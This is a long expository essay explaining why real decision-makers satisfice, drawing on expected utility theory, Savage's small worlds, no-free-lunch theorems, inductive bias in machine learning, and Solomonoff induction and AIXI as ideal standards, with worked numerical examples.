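# Why real decision-makers satisfice: built-in assumptions, bounded rationality and ideal rules

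## The argument and the ideas it uses

Satisficing means searching until an option meets a set threshold and then taking it, without looking for the best. The American economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea in 1955 as an alternative to the standard economic model of the time, in which a rational agent surveys every option and picks the one with the highest value. Economists, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists still disagree about whether people, animals and machines choose this way, and whether doing so is a mistake. One explanation of satisficing starts from the assumptions that every practical problem already contains when it reaches the person who has to solve it.

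Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* uses the example of selling a house. Buyers come one at a time, and the owner has to accept or refuse each offer before she hears the next. She considers $15,000 acceptable, so she takes the first offer of at least that amount. This amount is her aspiration level, which falls after a run of poor offers and rises after a run of good ones. One objection is that $16,000 and $25,000 both pass the test, although any sensible owner would prefer $25,000. Simon's main reply is that she may never have both offers in front of her. When a buyer offers $16,000, she has to refuse it to find out whether someone else will offer more.

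### The ideal rule

An owner who knew enough could calculate whether to wait. The standard rule for doing so is to maximise expected utility, where utility is a number that measures how much the decision-maker values an outcome. If an option P leads to outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its expected utility is

V(P) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

and the rule is to take the option for which V is highest. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the owner has an offer of $16,000, that only one more buyer will come, and that this buyer will pay $25,000 with probability 0.3 and $14,000 with probability 0.7. Let her utility simply be dollars. Accepting is worth 16,000. Refusing is worth 0.3 × 25,000 + 0.7 × 14,000 = 17,300, so she should refuse. If the chance of the high bid is only 0.1, refusing is worth 15,100 and she should accept. The answer changes at a chance of about 18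 per cent, and nothing in the formula tells her on which side of that line she stands.

With more buyers to come, the calculation starts from the last day and works backwards. Simon shows that the best acceptance price for any day equals what the owner can expect to get if she does not sell that day and goes on choosing as well as possible. If she must sell within three days, and each day's best offer is equally likely to be $12,000, $16,000 or $20,000, then on the third day she takes whatever comes, which is worth $16,000 on average. Her threshold on the second day is therefore $16,000. She would turn down $12,000 that day and wait, so she can expect (20,000 + 16,000 + 16,000) ÷ 3, or about $17,333, if she reaches the second day without selling. That is her threshold on the first day, so she should then accept only $20,000.

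The ideal seller thus has a threshold too, but she derives it differently from the satisficer. To do so she needs, as Simon puts it, virtually complete information about the offers on all later days. An owner without that information will start with a high price, watch what buyers offer, and adjust until she gets an offer she accepts, without calculating any probabilities. Her procedure is a heuristic, which is a simple procedure that ignores some information or options and does not guarantee the best result. Simon uses the broader term bounded rationality for the kind of rational behaviour open to agents with limited information, time and computing power.

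Expected utility owes its standing to a theorem as well as to its common sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences meet three conditions will choose as though maximising expected utility. First, she can rank any two gambles, and her rankings never run in a circle. Second, she treats no outcome as infinitely better than another. Third, if she prefers one gamble to another, she still does when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third gamble. Anyone who departs from the rule must therefore break at least one of these conditions, and many people find each of them hard to give up.

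But the theorem applies only to someone who already has a well-formed problem. Before the calculation can start, five things must be in place:

- a list of the options;
- a list of the states the world may be in, with the outcome of each option in each state;
- a probability for every state;
- a value for every outcome, on a single scale;
- the time, memory and method to compute the answer.

Simon remarked that a scheme of this kind does not allow for unanticipated consequences. Leonard Savage, the American statistician who extended the theory to cases where objective probabilities are unavailable, illustrated its demand for computation with a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, she would have to compute the digit, even if computing it cost more than the prize was worth. Savage wondered whether the theory could account for the effort of thinking,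 and suspected, but could not prove, that trying to do so would lead to paradox.

### Small worlds

Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, uses an omelette to show how the lists of acts, states and consequences come about. Five good eggs are in the bowl and a sixth is still in its shell. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The egg is either good or rotten, so three acts and two states give six consequences, from a six-egg omelette to five good eggs destroyed. If the cook doesn't know whether one rotten egg would spoil the whole omelette, Savage answers that there are four states instead of two. He deals with anything else that seems to be missing in the same way, by lengthening the lists.

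Taken to its limit, this remedy requires a person to make one decision now: a policy for her whole life that covers every state the world might be in. Savage called that "utterly ridiculous" because the task is too large. People can't do it even for a picnic or a game of chess. His theory is therefore meant for what he called a small world, a problem reduced until all its options, states and consequences can be listed and a person can look before she leaps. He admitted that he could not formulate criteria for reducing a problem in this way, and thought it might be a matter of judgement and experience.

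Cutting a decision down to a small world settles several questions that bear on the choice before anyone chooses. Savage's example is a man called Jones who can buy a sedan for a thousand dollars, buy a convertible for the same price, or keep his money. How much he would enjoy each option depends on things he doesn't yet know. The convertible is fragile and worth choosing only if he gets his long holiday somewhere warm, and he would want neither car if an illness in the family were about to empty his bank account. The obvious analysis leaves this out and treats the options as three sure enjoyments, so each "consequence" in the small world is really a gamble in the larger one. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, compares later theorists who apply Savage's axioms everywhere to people who measure triangles in a field, find that the angles add up to 180 degrees, and expect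 the same of a triangle drawn across the globe.

### Risk, ambiguity, uncertainty and intractability

A decision-maker can fall short of the five requirements in different ways, and much of the dispute about satisficing concerns which of these ways applies. The terms here follow *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a survey of six decades of research on the subject.

Under risk, the lists are complete and the probabilities known, as for a bet on a fair die. Under ambiguity the lists are complete but the probabilities are not known: someone bets on the colour of a ball from an urn and has no idea of the mix inside. Uncertainty goes deeper, because the lists themselves have gaps. An owner who wonders whether to hold on to her house for another five years cannot write down everything that might change its price, and so has nothing to which she could attach probabilities. (Economists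 often use "ambiguity" and "uncertainty" as synonyms, which hides the difference.)

Intractability is a separate difficulty that can arise even when nothing is unknown. A problem is intractable when it is solvable in principle but no known method keeps the running time feasible as the problem grows. The rules of chess, for example, fix every option and every result, but there are roughly 10¹²⁰ possible games, more than the estimated number of atoms in the universe.

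These categories do not always fit Savage's own remarks. Artinger and colleagues cite his picnic as a case of uncertainty because things may happen that nobody could foresee, but Savage's argument was about how much work planning takes, and he mentioned the picnic alongside chess. Binmore counts any game as a small world almost by definition. For a world to be small, someone must be able to list its contents and also to work through the list. Recognising both conditions resolves the disagreement, because chess meets only the first.

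### The argument in four steps

With these terms in hand, the argument from built-in assumptions to satisficing is short.

1. Every practical problem carries built-in assumptions about which options count, how to describe the situation and which patterns to expect.
2. An ideal principle gives no answer without such assumptions, or else no agent can carry it out.
3. Real agents are finite.
4. So they use procedures that are good enough for the problems they meet.

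Built-in assumptions are also called implicit bias, which here means anything that favours some answers before the data are considered, not unconscious social prejudice. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, use the phrase this way when they write that everyone, including scientists, relies on an implicit bias towards simplicity and structure.

Jones's cars illustrate the first step of the argument. Simon made the general point that any model of rational choice takes some things as given, including the alternatives, the pay-offs and the preferences. He observed that selecting these givens means making implicit assumptions about what the agent controls and what it must accept as fixed. Learning from data also requires assumptions. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) use the "no free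 lunch" theorems to argue that any method that makes meaningful predictions starts with a bias that did not come from the data.

The second step needs more care because its "or else" joins two claims, that no neutral ideal exists and that nobody can compute the ideal. Both apply to Solomonoff induction, a method proposed in 1964 for predicting any sequence. It takes every computer program that could have produced the data so far, gives a program of length ℓ the weight 2^−ℓ, so that shorter programs count for more, and predicts by their weighted vote. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) treats the two problems separately. A program's length depends on the language it is written in. After ten zeros, the method favours another zero in most familiar languages, but it can favour a one in a language where "ten zeros, then ones" is a shorter program than "all zeros". Someone has to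 choose the language, and that choice is a built-in assumption. Even if everybody agreed on a language, no program could compute the weights, because there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever finish.

In ordinary problems too, one claim can hold without the other. The house owner can work out her two-option sum by hand, but the answer depends entirely on the probability she started with. Perfect play in chess does not depend on anyone's prior beliefs, but it is still too hard to work out. An objection to one claim may therefore not affect the other. Neth also argues that the usual replies conflict: different versions of Solomonoff's method converge as data accumulate, and the method has computable approximations, but those approximations do not always converge.

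There is, however, one real link between the claims. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents a proof that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, we can build a sequence by repeatedly running the program and adding a bit to which it gave a probability of no more than one half. The result is a computable pattern that the program never learns to predict. So any predictor that someone can actually run will fail to learn some computable pattern, and which pattern that is depends on the predictor's design.

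The third step is the least controversial. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak called it the "finitary predicament", and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports his illustration. A person with only 140 logically independent beliefs who wanted to check them for consistency would face 2¹⁴⁰ combinations of true and false, a number of 43 digits, which would occupy a very fast supercomputer for 20 billion years. (The encyclopedia calls these pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs. The explosion comes from the combinations.)

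The argument is most open to objection at step 4, because the conclusion needs much more than step 1 provides. In the three-day house sale, the assumptions about offers and dates allowed the owner to find the best policy. The fact that agents are finite supports the conclusion but does not establish it, since a finite agent might instead optimise exactly within a small model, approximate the ideal, or copy the neighbours. Whether agents satisfice is an empirical question, and the further claim that their procedures are good enough requires a standard of "enough". The Stanford Encyclopedia separates questions about what people do, what they should do given their capacities, and what standard to judge them by. The word "so" in step 4 makes it easy to confuse these questions.

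There are four views on these steps. Defenders of the ideal accept that nobody can follow it but still use it to measure how well anyone is doing. Ebtekar and colleagues, for example, call Solomonoff induction a formal optimum for inference with infinite computing power. Simon held that limited agents choose by satisficing, and that a theory of rational choice should start from their limits. Artinger and colleagues go further and argue that under uncertainty or intractability, a satisficing rule can do better than a complex one that tries to optimise. Others reply that satisficing is itself optimising once one accounts for the resources that search and thought use. This is close to what the survey *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023) describes as bounded optimality, where an agent does at least as well as any other agent could with the same computing resources.

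## Why no problem comes without assumptions

Anyone who chooses has to predict. The house owner's decision depended on the chance that the next buyer would pay $25,000, which she could estimate only from past bids and sales. If that evidence were enough on its own, this part of her problem would need no built-in assumptions, and step 1 of the argument would fail. The main case for step 1 therefore comes from philosophers and computer scientists who have studied inference from past cases to new ones.

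### Hume's problem and Mitchell's learner

In the eighteenth century the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what justifies such inferences. Everyone expects the sun to rise tomorrow because it always has. Logic alone doesn't support this, since a tomorrow without a sunrise would contradict nothing that has happened so far. The fact that inferences from past to future have usually worked doesn't justify it either, because concluding that they will keep working is another inference of the same kind, which makes the argument circular. Hume thought that all these inferences assume that nature is uniform, and that nobody can establish this without already relying on it.

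The American computer scientist Tom Mitchell made a related point about programs that learn a concept from examples. In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), he defined bias as any basis for choosing one generalisation over another, apart from consistency with the examples. A program without bias has to allow for every possible way of sorting cases into members and non-members of the concept. Mitchell concluded that such a program can classify only the examples it was given.

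*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds. Each kind is either tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for tastiness. Someone who has tried six kinds has ruled out all but four rules. Those four cover every combination of tasty and not tasty for the two untried kinds, so for either kind, two of the rules make it tasty and two do not. Trying a seventh kind leaves two rules, one that makes the eighth kind tasty and one that does not.

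### The counting proof

The same count works for any finite problem. Ebtekar and colleagues state it for functions that assign one of k outputs to each of n inputs. Suppose a learner has observed the correct output for m of the inputs. A function that agrees with these observations can still take any of the k values at each of the other n − m inputs, so k^(n−m) functions remain. If we fix the output for one unseen input, the other n − m − 1 unseen inputs are still free, which leaves k^(n−m−1) functions. This number is the same whichever output we fix, so the remaining functions are split equally among the k possible outputs for that input.

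In their example, the inputs and the outputs are both the whole numbers from 0 to 18. The learner sees that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and has to predict f(0). There are 19¹⁶ functions that fit, about 288 quintillion, and exactly 19¹⁵ of them, about 15 quintillion, give each of the 19 possible answers. Most people would guess 0, because the function f₁(x) = x fits the data and looks natural. But so does

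f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

where one divides the result by 19 and keeps the remainder. The added product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so f₂ matches all three observations, yet it gives f₂(0) = 9.

This count doesn't involve probability. Inferring that the values of f(0) are equally well supported because equally many functions give each one requires treating all the functions alike. A statistician who gives every function the same prior probability will assign 1/19 to each value of f(0) both before and after she sees the data. Testing wouldn't help her. If she drew functions at random from those that fit, tried each on some further observations, and kept the first one that passed, that function would still do no better than chance on inputs she had left out of both the training and the test.

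### Learning from past problems

Using past experience to choose assumptions itself requires an assumption, which is the circularity that Hume described. People rarely meet a problem with no history, and they may prefer f₁ because straight lines have worked before. Ebtekar and colleagues show the circularity by applying their count a second time, with each "input" now a whole problem and each "output" the complete function that solves it. In the 19-point example there are 19¹⁹ such functions, about 2 × 10²⁴. However many earlier problems a learner has seen fully solved, there are still equally many continuations for each possible solution to the next one.

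Machine-learning researchers do build systems that learn their biases from earlier tasks, by assuming that the tasks have something in common. In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, Baxter (2000) says his model's central assumption is that the learner is in an environment of related tasks. Experience can then replace an expert's guess about one task, but someone still has to assume that the tasks are related.

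Ebtekar and colleagues use a toy model to test whether evolution can work without assumptions, since microbes billions of years ago presumably made none. An infinite population contains creatures that each compute one fixed function on the 19 numbers. Every day the environment presents a number x, and only the creatures that respond with x survive. The numbers on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. If the original population contains all functions in equal shares, one creature in 19 survives each day, and the survivors of the third day do no better on the fourth than their ancestors did on the first. Selection removes the creatures that fail without making the others any better at inputs they never faced.

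A small bias at the start changes this. Suppose (the share is invented) that one creature in a thousand computes f₁ from the beginning and the rest cover all functions evenly. After three days, the f₁ creatures make up about 87 per cent of the survivors, and about 88 per cent of these survivors live through a fourth day on which the number is 0. But the bias hurts if the environment rewards f₂ instead. The first three days then leave exactly the same survivors, and fewer than 1 per cent of them survive the fourth, compared with 5 per cent in the unbiased population.

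Ebtekar and colleagues think that real evolution began with a helpful bias, because molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, which makes simple circuits more common than complicated ones. So a built-in assumption can lie in the chemistry from which a learner forms, and nobody has to believe it.

### Wolpert's theorems and the uniform average

The American scientist David Wolpert published the best-known results of this kind in the 1990s under the name "no free lunch", and the computer scientist Cullen Schaffer published a version in 1994. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate them with a three-day forecast of whether breakfast will be tasty, which has eight possible histories. A forecasting algorithm needs one guess for the first day, two for the second (one for each outcome of the first day), and four for the third (one for each pair of earlier outcomes). With seven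 guesses, there are 2⁷ = 128 possible algorithms. For any algorithm, each pattern of right and wrong guesses occurs in exactly one history, so it makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two in three, and three in one. All 128 algorithms therefore have the same average error of one half.

Wolpert inferred that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. On his reading, choosing the method that does best on data held back for testing (cross-validation) is no more justified than choosing the one that does worst ("anti-cross-validation").

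This inference depends on giving every possible situation the same weight. If all ways of labelling the unseen cases are equally likely, each unseen label is like the toss of a fair coin, whatever the earlier labels were. Bharat Rao and colleagues objected in 1995 that this describes a universe in which learning is impossible, so it is unsurprising that every learning method fails there. Wolpert had written in 1992 that nobody can rule out such a universe by reasoning alone, and in 1996 he argued that anyone who favours a particular algorithm has to show that the world suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the burden of proof is instead on Wolpert, since he introduced the equal weights and gave no good reason for them.

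They propose a weaker statement that doesn't need weights. Every algorithm that works from data alone performs badly in some situation where another algorithm performs well. In the 19-point example, whatever value an algorithm predicts for f(0), some function that fits the data has a different value there. If that function is the true one, the prediction is wrong, and an algorithm that always outputs that function is right. Putnam's construction of a pattern that a given predictor never learns is another example.

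Step 1 needs only this weaker statement. The criticism of Wolpert's equal weights even supports it, because it implies that treating all possibilities alike is an assumption, just as favouring some of them is. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz, whom Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite, observes that someone who gives every sequence of outcomes the same probability is certain in advance that the world is irregular.

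### Where the assumptions enter

In practice, much of the bias is in place before any learning begins, starting with the list of possible answers. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes such as airplanes, frogs and trucks. A program that has learned to choose among these ten classes will put a photograph of a mango into one of them, because it can give no other answer.

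The language in which a learner describes its cases matters just as much. *Evaluation and Selection of Biases* (Gordon and desJardins, 1995) gives the example of a learner that has to find out which blocks will stand firmly on a table. Only shape makes a difference, but the learner can also perceive size and colour. After seeing a blue cube stand and a red ball roll away, a learner that describes blocks by colour will conclude that blue blocks are stable, while one that describes them by shape will conclude that cubes are. Both conclusions fit everything the learner has seen. *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* (Utgoff and Mitchell, 1982) points out that a fixed language may make the right concept impossible to describe, and therefore to learn. A learner with words only for colours will never arrive at cubes, however many blocks it sees. Utgoff and Mitchell's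 remedy was a program that extends its own language, but it needed other sources of knowledge to recommend plausible extensions.

A preference for the simplest description also depends on the language used, as it does in Solomonoff induction, so it does not avoid the need for assumptions. Ebtekar and colleagues note that any set of starting probabilities amounts to a preference for simplicity in some code. If each possibility with probability p gets a code word of about log₂(1/p) bits, whatever one already thought likely will have a short description.

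A learner usually considers only some of the hypotheses that its language can express, and these form its hypothesis class. In the 19-point example, the class might be all polynomials up to the third degree, of which there are 19⁴ = 130,321. Exactly 19 of them pass through the three observations, one for each possible value of f(0), so this class gives no guidance. Two smaller classes, with 361 members each, do give definite predictions. The only straight line that fits is f₁, and the only polynomial of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀ that fits is f₂, but one predicts 0 and the other 9.

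Ebtekar and colleagues rigged the second class by building it around f₂, but they argue that this doesn't explain what is wrong with it. Without a prior preference for straight lines, we have no reason to favor either class, because each works well if its own function is the true one and badly if the other is. "Use the lowest degree" isn't a safe general rule either. A function that rounds every number down to the nearest ten is easy to describe, but low-degree polynomials fit it terribly.

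### The choice that a learning method makes

Even after someone has settled the options, the language and the hypothesis class, many hypotheses may fit the data equally well. The learning method then determines which one is chosen, often without anyone having planned it.

In the smallest case, a model has two adjustable numbers, or weights, and predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two inputs. Its only training example has the inputs 1 and 2 and the correct output 5. Infinitely many pairs of weights fit this example perfectly, since any pair with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 does. Gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, starts from some pair and repeatedly moves in the direction in which the squared error falls fastest. Here that direction is always a multiple of (1, 2), because the error depends on the weights only through w₁ + 2w₂.

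If the weights start at (0, 0), the prediction is 5 too low. When each step equals one tenth of the shortfall times (1, 2), the weights move to (0.5, 1), then to (0.75, 1.5), and approach (1, 2) as the shortfall halves each time. If the weights start at (3, 0), the prediction is only 2 too low, and the same procedure moves them through (3.2, 0.4) and (3.3, 0.6) towards (3.4, 0.8). Both end points reproduce the training example exactly, so the choice between them depends on the starting point. For a new case with inputs 1 and 0, the first model predicts 1 and the second predicts 3.4.

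Gradient descent ends at the perfect fit nearest its starting point. If it starts from (0, 0), this is the solution with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights. Sterkenburg and colleagues report the general result for linear models that have at least as many weights as training examples. They call such a preference an implicit inductive bias, because nobody designed the method to have it. Machine-learning researchers often shorten this to "implicit bias". This use of the phrase is narrower than the one in step 1, because it covers what the training method adds but not the framing of the problem.

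"Nearest" also depends on how one describes the inputs. Suppose someone records the second input in millimetres instead of centimetres, so that the training example has inputs 1 and 20. Gradient descent from (0, 0) then reaches weights of about 0.012 and 0.249. Changing only the unit has lowered the prediction for a case with inputs 1 and 0 from 1 to about 0.012.

### Simplicity in neural networks

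Large neural networks have made this kind of bias a subject of dispute. According to classical statistical theory, a model flexible enough to fit anything will overfit, matching its training examples but failing on new ones. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in a standard set of images with random ones and found that ordinary networks could still learn them almost perfectly. The same networks did well on new images when trained on the true labels. Because they could also memorise random labels, a small hypothesis class could not explain their success.

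A popular explanation is that training favours simple functions among those that fit. Wilson (2025) defends a version of this in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. He recommends a "soft inductive bias", which keeps every hypothesis available but ranks some above others. One example is a degree-15 polynomial with a penalty that grows with the power of x. It uses high powers only when the data require them, and in his tests on three problems it did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised degree-15 polynomial, whatever the amount of data.

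Wilson also argues that an old theorem already covers neural networks. Give each hypothesis h a weight P(h) before seeing the data. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[(log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) ÷ 2n]

where R(h) is the expected error rate on new cases and R̂(h) is the error rate on n training examples. If hypotheses with short descriptions get more weight, a network that one can compress into a small file has a large P(h), and its error on new cases can't be much higher than its training error. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, a network that compresses to 10,000 bits has an error rate at most 26 percentage points above its training error. At 100,000 bits the margin is 83 points, and beyond about 144,000 bits the formula allows any error rate at all. This agrees with what Zhang and colleagues found. Random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes contain about 166,000 bits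 of information, so a network that has memorised them will almost never compress far enough for the theorem to promise anything.

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that this still leaves a gap. Classical theory proves that a learner with a sufficiently limited class of hypotheses will do about as well on new cases as on old ones, whatever the world is like, provided that all the examples are drawn independently from the same source. They know of no comparable theorem about the simplicity of a single function. Bounds like Wilson's do apply to single functions, but they are informative only if the functions that fit the data also compress well under the chosen weights, which is an assumption about the problem. They think the word "simplicity" makes that assumption look like a familiar rule of method.

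The two sides are partly answering different questions. Once someone has trained a network and found that it fits the data and can be compressed, Wilson's bound limits its error without assuming that the world is simple. But the bound doesn't explain why such a network exists. It also holds for weights that favour a quite different sort of function, so it can't be the reason for favouring short descriptions. Sterkenburg and colleagues have the better case on that question.

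*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) connects two of the measures of simplicity in this debate. Musat studies networks that run the same layers repeatedly and store their weights with fixed precision. If the shortest program for a function has length K, the smallest weight norm with which such a network can compute the function grows in proportion to K ÷ log K. Small weights and short programs therefore go together, at least for functions with long programs. But the theorem concerns the network with the smallest possible norm, which training may never reach, and it doesn't show that either small weights or short programs are a guide to the truth.

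Experiments can partly answer whether a preference for simple functions helps. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trace this preference largely to the activation function, the calculation that each unit of a network applies to its input. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. They used a program to search for activation functions that would generalise better on particular tasks, and tested the results on more than 20 data sets. For classifying images, the new activation functions barely improved on ReLU, and some closely resembled ones already in wide use. On 16 data sets in the form of tables, networks with ReLU mostly did worse than decision trees, and networks with the new activation functions closed the gap by learning more complex functions.

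Their comparison on handwritten digits is most relevant to step 1. Given the same pictures and right answers, a network can treat the digits as ten names and choose one, or as quantities and estimate a number. ReLU was close to the best when the network picked a name, but the new activation functions were clearly better when it estimated a number. So how someone poses a question can change which built-in assumptions suit it.

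### Assumptions as an input

None of this makes every learning method arbitrary. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that the no-free-lunch theorems are about algorithms that go straight from data to a conclusion, whereas many standard algorithms also need a model. In Bayesian learning, the model comes with a prior probability distribution. In empirical risk minimisation, the model is a hypothesis class F, from which the algorithm selects the member that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. The user has to state her assumptions before such an algorithm can run, so it makes little sense to fault the algorithm for having none of its own. It should be judged by how well it does with the model it is given.

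By that test, some algorithms are demonstrably better than others. If the examples are independent draws from one source and F is finite, the expected error rate of empirical risk minimisation exceeds that of the best rule in F by at most √(log|F| ÷ 2n). With 1,000 examples, this bound is about 5 percentage points for 361 rules and only about 8 for a million. By the same mathematics, an algorithm that selected the rule with the most mistakes would approach the error rate of the worst rule in F. A similar guarantee distinguishes cross-validation from its opposite, so Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject Wolpert's claim that the two are equally justified.

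The guarantee is relative to the model, however, and even the best member of a poor class is poor. Justifying the choice of class takes further assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss a suggestion by the philosopher Elliott Sober that makes this less alarming. Hume argued that every inference from experience needs some assumption and concluded that there is one assumption they all need, which does not follow. An owner who prices her house from last year's sales assumes something about her local market, and she can look for evidence about that without defending the uniformity of nature. Her evidence will rest on other assumptions, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that this regress may never end. They also admit that their reply fits deep learning less well, because it is hard to separate the model from the algorithm there.

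Although nobody can do without assumptions, some are better than others. Gordon Belot, another philosopher whose results Sterkenburg and Grünwald report, showed that certain problems of predicting sequences have no best algorithm, because for every algorithm there is a better one that succeeds in all the same cases and in others too.

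## The view that ideal principles remain the standard

Some prediction problems have no best algorithm, and where a best rule exists, often nobody can carry it out. Defenders of ideal principles accept both points but argue that we can still use a rule to judge how well people and machines do, even if none of them can follow it.

### Judging a procedure and following one

In the three-day house sale, the ideal seller holds out for at least $20,000 on the first day and $16,000 on the second, and averages about $18,222. A second owner, who calculates nothing, takes the first offer of at least $16,000, or whatever comes on the last day, and averages about $17,778. A third takes the first offer of any size and averages $16,000. An observer who knows the odds can rank all three, although no owner has to do the sums herself.

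A standard of evaluation ranks choices or methods by how good they are, whereas a decision procedure is the series of steps someone follows to choose. A procedure that tries to work out the ideal choice can produce a worse result by the ideal standard. If the second owner paid an adviser $500 to work out the ideal policy, she would average $17,722 and end up slightly worse off by that standard.

Sterkenburg compares this defence with ideal epistemology, a branch of philosophy that looks for norms of rationality that real thinkers could not satisfy but might approximate. Ray Solomonoff, who invented Solomonoff induction, wrote in 1997 that it could serve as a "gold standard" in this sense.

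Comparing the second owner with the third requires only their two averages. Adding the ideal policy to the comparison shows that the second owner could gain at most another $444 by choosing better.

### How Solomonoff induction works

Solomonoff induction is meant to provide such a ceiling for predicting any sequence. It starts with a universal computer, which can run any program given the right code. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* explains the programs' starting weights with coin flips. If coin flips choose each bit of the computer's program, a particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^−ℓ, and that probability is its weight. No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1.

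A version with only three programs (the lengths are invented) shows the remaining steps.

| Program | Length | Starting weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print zeros forever | 3 bits | 32/256 | 0000… |
| Alternate zero and one | 5 bits | 8/256 | 0101… |
| Print three zeros, then ones | 8 bits | 1/256 | 0001… |

Suppose the first bit is 0. All three programs fit, and the first and third predict another 0, so the method gives a second 0 a probability of 33/41, or about 80 per cent. A second 0 rules out the alternating program. After three zeros, the probability of a fourth is 32/33, or about 97 per cent. If the fourth bit is 1 instead, only the third program still fits, and it determines every later prediction.

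Programs may also give probabilities for the next bit. The method then multiplies each program's weight by the probability it gave to the bit that occurred, so a program that predicted badly loses influence without being eliminated. The full method does this with every possible program at once.

### The error bound

The method's main guarantee comes from one inequality. The vote multiplies each program's probabilities by that program's weight, so it gives any sequence at least 2^−ℓ times the probability assigned to that sequence by a program of length ℓ.

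We can turn this into a limit on errors by measuring them with log loss, which is log₂(1/p) bits when a predictor gave probability p to what then happened. A predictor that treats every bit as a fair coin toss loses one bit each time. The vote's total loss exceeds that of any program by no more than the program's length, however long the data run. In the small example, the third program predicts 0001 without loss, and the vote loses about 5.4 bits, which is within the inequality's limit of 8.

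A related bound covers data from a random source. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* compares Solomonoff's method with an "informed" predictor that knows the true probabilities. At each step, take the difference between the two predictors' probabilities for the next bit and square it. Then, apart from a fixed constant,

expected total of the squared differences ≤ (ln 2 ÷ 2) × K

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the true source. If K is 100, the total is at most about 35, even if the sequence never ends. An error of ten percentage points adds 0.01 to the total, so on average the method can be that far off, or further, no more than about 3,500 times.

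The bound assumes only that some program can compute the source's probabilities, which *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* calls a very weak assumption. Sterkenburg points out that it is still an assumption about the world. It is hard to know how anyone would check it.

### From prediction to action

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's method from predicting to acting, and called the resulting agent AIXI. At each step the agent acts, and its environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. AIXI considers every program that could be its environment, keeps those that fit the history so far, and gives shorter programs more weight. It then takes the action with the highest expected total of future rewards, giving later rewards less weight. AIXI is an expected-utility maximiser that gets its probabilities from program lengths. If it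 were selling a house, it would start with every computable account of how buyers behave.

Two results seemed to establish AIXI as the ideal for action. Hutter proved that it is Pareto optimal. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains this to mean that no other agent can earn more than AIXI in one environment without earning less in another. AIXI also gets the highest possible score on a measure of intelligence that Hutter devised with Shane Legg, which averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones.

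Neither result means that AIXI would do well in a particular environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* observes that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. A system built to drive starts with a lot of knowledge about roads, so it would drive better than AIXI but do worse in almost every other environment.

### Why no machine can compute either ideal

Computing the weighted vote requires knowing what every program that reproduces the data prints next, but no general method can tell whether a program is slow or will never print again.

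Waiting longer doesn't reliably improve the estimate. Suppose that after an hour the programs that have reproduced the data have a total weight of 0.010, and that 0.008 of this belongs to programs that predict a 0. The estimated probability of a 0 is then 80 per cent. If a six-bit program that had seemed stuck now reproduces the data and prints a 1, its weight of about 0.016 lowers the estimate to about 31 per cent. Sterkenburg emphasises that the estimates eventually settle on the right value, but nobody can be sure that the next one will be closer to it than the last.

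Putnam showed that no predictor that learns every computable pattern can actually be run, however cleverly it is designed. AIXI cannot be run either, because it needs the same predictions to compare its actions.

The comparison with the house sale is therefore imperfect. An observer can calculate the ideal seller's $18,222 and measure each owner against it, but cannot calculate what Solomonoff induction would have predicted. Solomonoff induction can serve as a standard only through theorems that bound how far it is from other predictors.

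### The machine as a built-in assumption

The main objection to both ideals is that program lengths depend on the reference machine, the universal computer that runs the programs. Defenders usually reply with the invariance theorem. One universal computer can run another's programs with an interpreter, so changing the machine adds at most the interpreter's length to K. If the interpreter takes 1,000 bits, a source with a 100-bit program on one machine may need 1,100 bits on the other. The error bound then rises from about 35 to about 381, and the number of possible ten-point errors rises from about 3,500 to about 38,000.

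These numbers are finite, but so is any real data set, and a limit of 38,000 errors gives no protection to an owner with records of 200 past sales. Sterkenburg adds that the theorem holds only for machines fixed in advance. Someone who already has a particular sequence can find two machines that give it complexities as far apart as she likes.

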